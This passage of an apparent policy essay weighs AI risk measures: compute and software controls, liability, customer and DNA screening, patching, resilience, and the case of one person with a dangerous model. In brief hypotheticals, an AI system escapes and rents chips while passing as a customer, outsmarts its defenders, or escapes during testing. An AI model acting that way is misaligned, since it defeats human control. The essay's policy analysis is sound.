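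| Data-centre chips | Misuse and loss of control of new frontier models | Hidden sites, countries outside the deal, better training methods | Slightly higher prices; better AI arrives later | Easily for registration, less so for a treaty | Inspecting large clusters passes; a training ban depends on the size of the danger |
| Consumer hardware | Very little today | Old cards, imports, linked machines | Worse or dearer computers for games, video and science | Partly, since weakened chips stay in use for years | Fails for now |
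| What software a device may run | Misuse of downloadable models | Older machines, broken locks | Control over their own devices | With difficulty, once every device has a lock | Locking all devices fails; delaying one dangerous model might pass |
| Programming tools | Some hacking | Free compilers; open-weight agents | Harder to learn, repair and inspect software | Quickly for online agents | Licensing programmers fails; vetting for the most dangerous functions passes |
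| Research or knowledge | Cheaper training of dangerous models | Private work, publication abroad | Fewer teachers and independent experts | The law, yes; lost years of research, no | A general ban fails; secrecy for specific weapon designs might pass |

Inspecting large clusters passes because it is the only measure in the table that could reveal a developer about to lose control of its own model, and most people would never notice the inspections. A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to justify, because it would stop a lot of harmless work and its necessity depends on the starting risk, which Naam and Mowshowitz disagree about. The MIRI draft could also be better tailored. Exempting sites with fewer than some generous number of gaming cards would protect internet cafés and university computer rooms without weakening the treaty much.

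A limit on consumer gaming cards could hardly be necessary, because one good card would need about 380 years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That would change if somebody trained a model near the frontier on scattered home computers. Instead of regulating the cards now, a government could pass a law that restricts them only if that happens.

Whether a restriction on software is justified depends largely on what a government can reverse. A developer that withholds a model's weights for a year can publish them later, but nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. This supports delaying a particular model when testers have shown that it has a dangerous ability, but not permanently banning all new open-weight models, which would also cover models that can do nothing especially dangerous.

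Requiring vetting for exploit-writing passes the test because people can still program without being vetted. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable would have failed the tailoring requirement because it shut out every user. By Anthropic's account, it would also have failed the necessity requirement, because weaker models could do the same damage.

In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The government could not sustain even this order, which covered one article about one weapon. MIRI's draft would forbid teaching and publishing across a whole field of research, much of it useful for ordinary software.

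### Punishment and liability

Supporters of a right to compute would punish harmful acts rather than restrict the tools. For most crimes this is the right approach. Someone who uses an AI to defraud a pensioner has broken the same law as someone who uses a telephone, the police can often find the culprit, and a court can order repayment. The police can also intervene before the harm is complete, because planning an attack with others or trying to make a biological weapon is already a crime. But they need to learn of the plan, and a person working alone with a model at home may tell nobody. Criminal law also does little to prevent loss of control, since the threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system and its developers may have intended no harm.

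*Liability* makes developers pay for damage that their systems cause, so they have a reason to prevent it. It suits accidents of moderate size, such as an agent that deletes a customer's records. It works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

- Expected damage to everyone: 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion
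- Most the developer can expect to pay: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A $5 billion precaution that removes the danger would be well worth the cost to society, but the developer would lose money on it. American nuclear law has the same problem. It requires reactor operators to carry insurance and share the cost of a large accident, but caps their combined liability at roughly $16 billion.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have turned into disasters, and that developers be required to carry insurance. This would make companies pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe. But the proposal depends on small accidents happening first and on someone noticing them. Liability is weaker still for open-weight models, because the developer may be a foreign company or a group of volunteers, and the person who caused the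 harm may have retrained the model.

### Checks on customers, DNA and software

A company that rents out AI chips can verify the identity of its large customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies check who their foreign customers are and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Such checks address misuse that takes a lot of computing, and a threshold can exempt small customers, such as a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. The checks could also help a little with loss of control, because an AI system that escaped and tried to rent chips would have to pass as a legitimate customer.

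The checks fail when a criminal uses a shell company or a stolen identity, or when the attacker owns the chips. They also reveal little about danger from the largest AI developers, which would pass any identity check and often have their own data centres.

Screening DNA orders targets a step closer to the harm. Making a virus from its genetic sequence takes physical DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Companies that screen compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the buyer is. This addresses biological misuse whether the buyer's instructions came from an AI or a textbook, without requiring anyone to inspect the buyer's computer.

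Current screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In an FBI-approved test, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 delivered them. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After the researchers and the software's makers patched the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigns most likely to work. A government could close some of the gaps by requiring every supplier to screen orders and share information about suspicious ones. The rules would also have to cover benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. Even perfect screening would not protect against chemical weapons or hacking.

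For hacking, the equivalent is to fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later. Many organisations had not installed it, and the attack spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Models such as Claude Mythos have since made flaws much quicker to find, so delays in installing fixes matter more. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which is due to apply from December 2027, will require makers of most digital products to supply security updates, usually for at least five years.

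Fixing security flaws faster puts no new restrictions on anyone's computer, and it protects against both human attackers and AI systems that break into networks. It works less well for old equipment and for organisations without staff to make the fixes. A hospital scanner, for example, may run software whose maker has gone out of business, and if the device is locked, the hospital can't legally or practically repair it alone.

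### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means that attacks and accidents do less damage and people recover faster. Examples include clean indoor air, stocks of protective equipment, backups that an intruder cannot reach, and power grids that engineers can restart by hand. These defences work even if nobody knows who will attack or which model they will use, and they also help against natural epidemics and ordinary breakdowns. They hardly need justification under Montana's test, because they don't restrict anyone's computer.

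The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what it can do. If so, there is time to prepare. But building resilience also requires organisations to change, so it will be slow for the same reasons, while an attacker who needs only a model and a computer can act without reforming an institution first.

Covid-19 showed that defences can be developed quickly and still arrive too late to prevent many deaths. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused at least 3 million deaths in 2020. Vaccine developers now aim for 100 days, which would save many lives but still leave more than three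 months in which an attacker could release another pathogen.

Resilience is weakest against the loss of control that Scher and colleagues fear. A backup helps after an AI agent has damaged a network, but it would be much less useful against a system that was smarter than the defenders and working to defeat all their defences. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. How far a government can rely on resilience depends largely on whether it would.

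### One person with an ordinary computer

The hardest case for all these alternatives is a model that runs on a gaming card and lets one person with no special training kill a great many people. Suppose, as in Bostrom's example, that one user in a million would try. The chance that at least one person would try is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with ten million. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but any small share leads to the same problem if enough people have the model.

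Punishment would come too late, because it prevents harm only by deterring people or by stopping them from attacking again. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway and killed at least 13 people. Japan executed the cult's leader in 2018. The threat of execution had not deterred him, and if the attack had been more effective, preventing a second one would have been too late. The cult had also sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but nobody became ill because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. It had money and trained scientists but lacked the knowledge to carry out the attack properly, which a capable AI model might supply.

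A ban on the model after its release would not do much better. If nine-tenths of ten million users deleted their copies, a million would remain, and the chance of an attack would still be 63%. That assumes would-be killers obey as often as everyone else, but they would probably be the least likely to obey. The police would have to search private computers to find the remaining copies. A scanner that checked a billion machines and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would send the police to 100,000 innocent owners.

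Controls on training are easier to enforce because they apply before there is a file to copy and don't require inspecting people's laptops. A big training run takes weeks or months, which leaves time to correct some enforcement mistakes, while a finished model can be copied in minutes. Missing one small cluster usually matters little because it could not have trained such a model, but a search of homes may fail if it misses a single copy.

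These advantages shrink as training gets cheaper. Thieves might also copy a dangerous model from its developer, so the developer would need security good enough to stop them. In biology, a government could still rely on physical bottlenecks, because a model on a home computer cannot make DNA. That is a reason to fix DNA screening long before anyone considers searching computers. An attack made entirely over the internet has no such bottleneck, so defence would depend on repairs and on keeping essential systems off the network.

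Montana's test is hard to meet here because a government has to demonstrate a danger that nobody can measure until the model has been trained. If judges demanded the kind of proof that California lacked in the video-game case, it might become available only after an attack. A government could partly solve this problem by regulating release separately from training. It could require developers of the largest models to test them on guarded servers, and to withhold the weights of any model that gave untrained people substantial help with a weapon. The test results would then be the evidence of danger. The rule would apply to a few dozen companies, and it could expire for each model once defences had caught up. A model could still escape its developers' control during training or testing, and a government would have to act on a forecast to address that risk.
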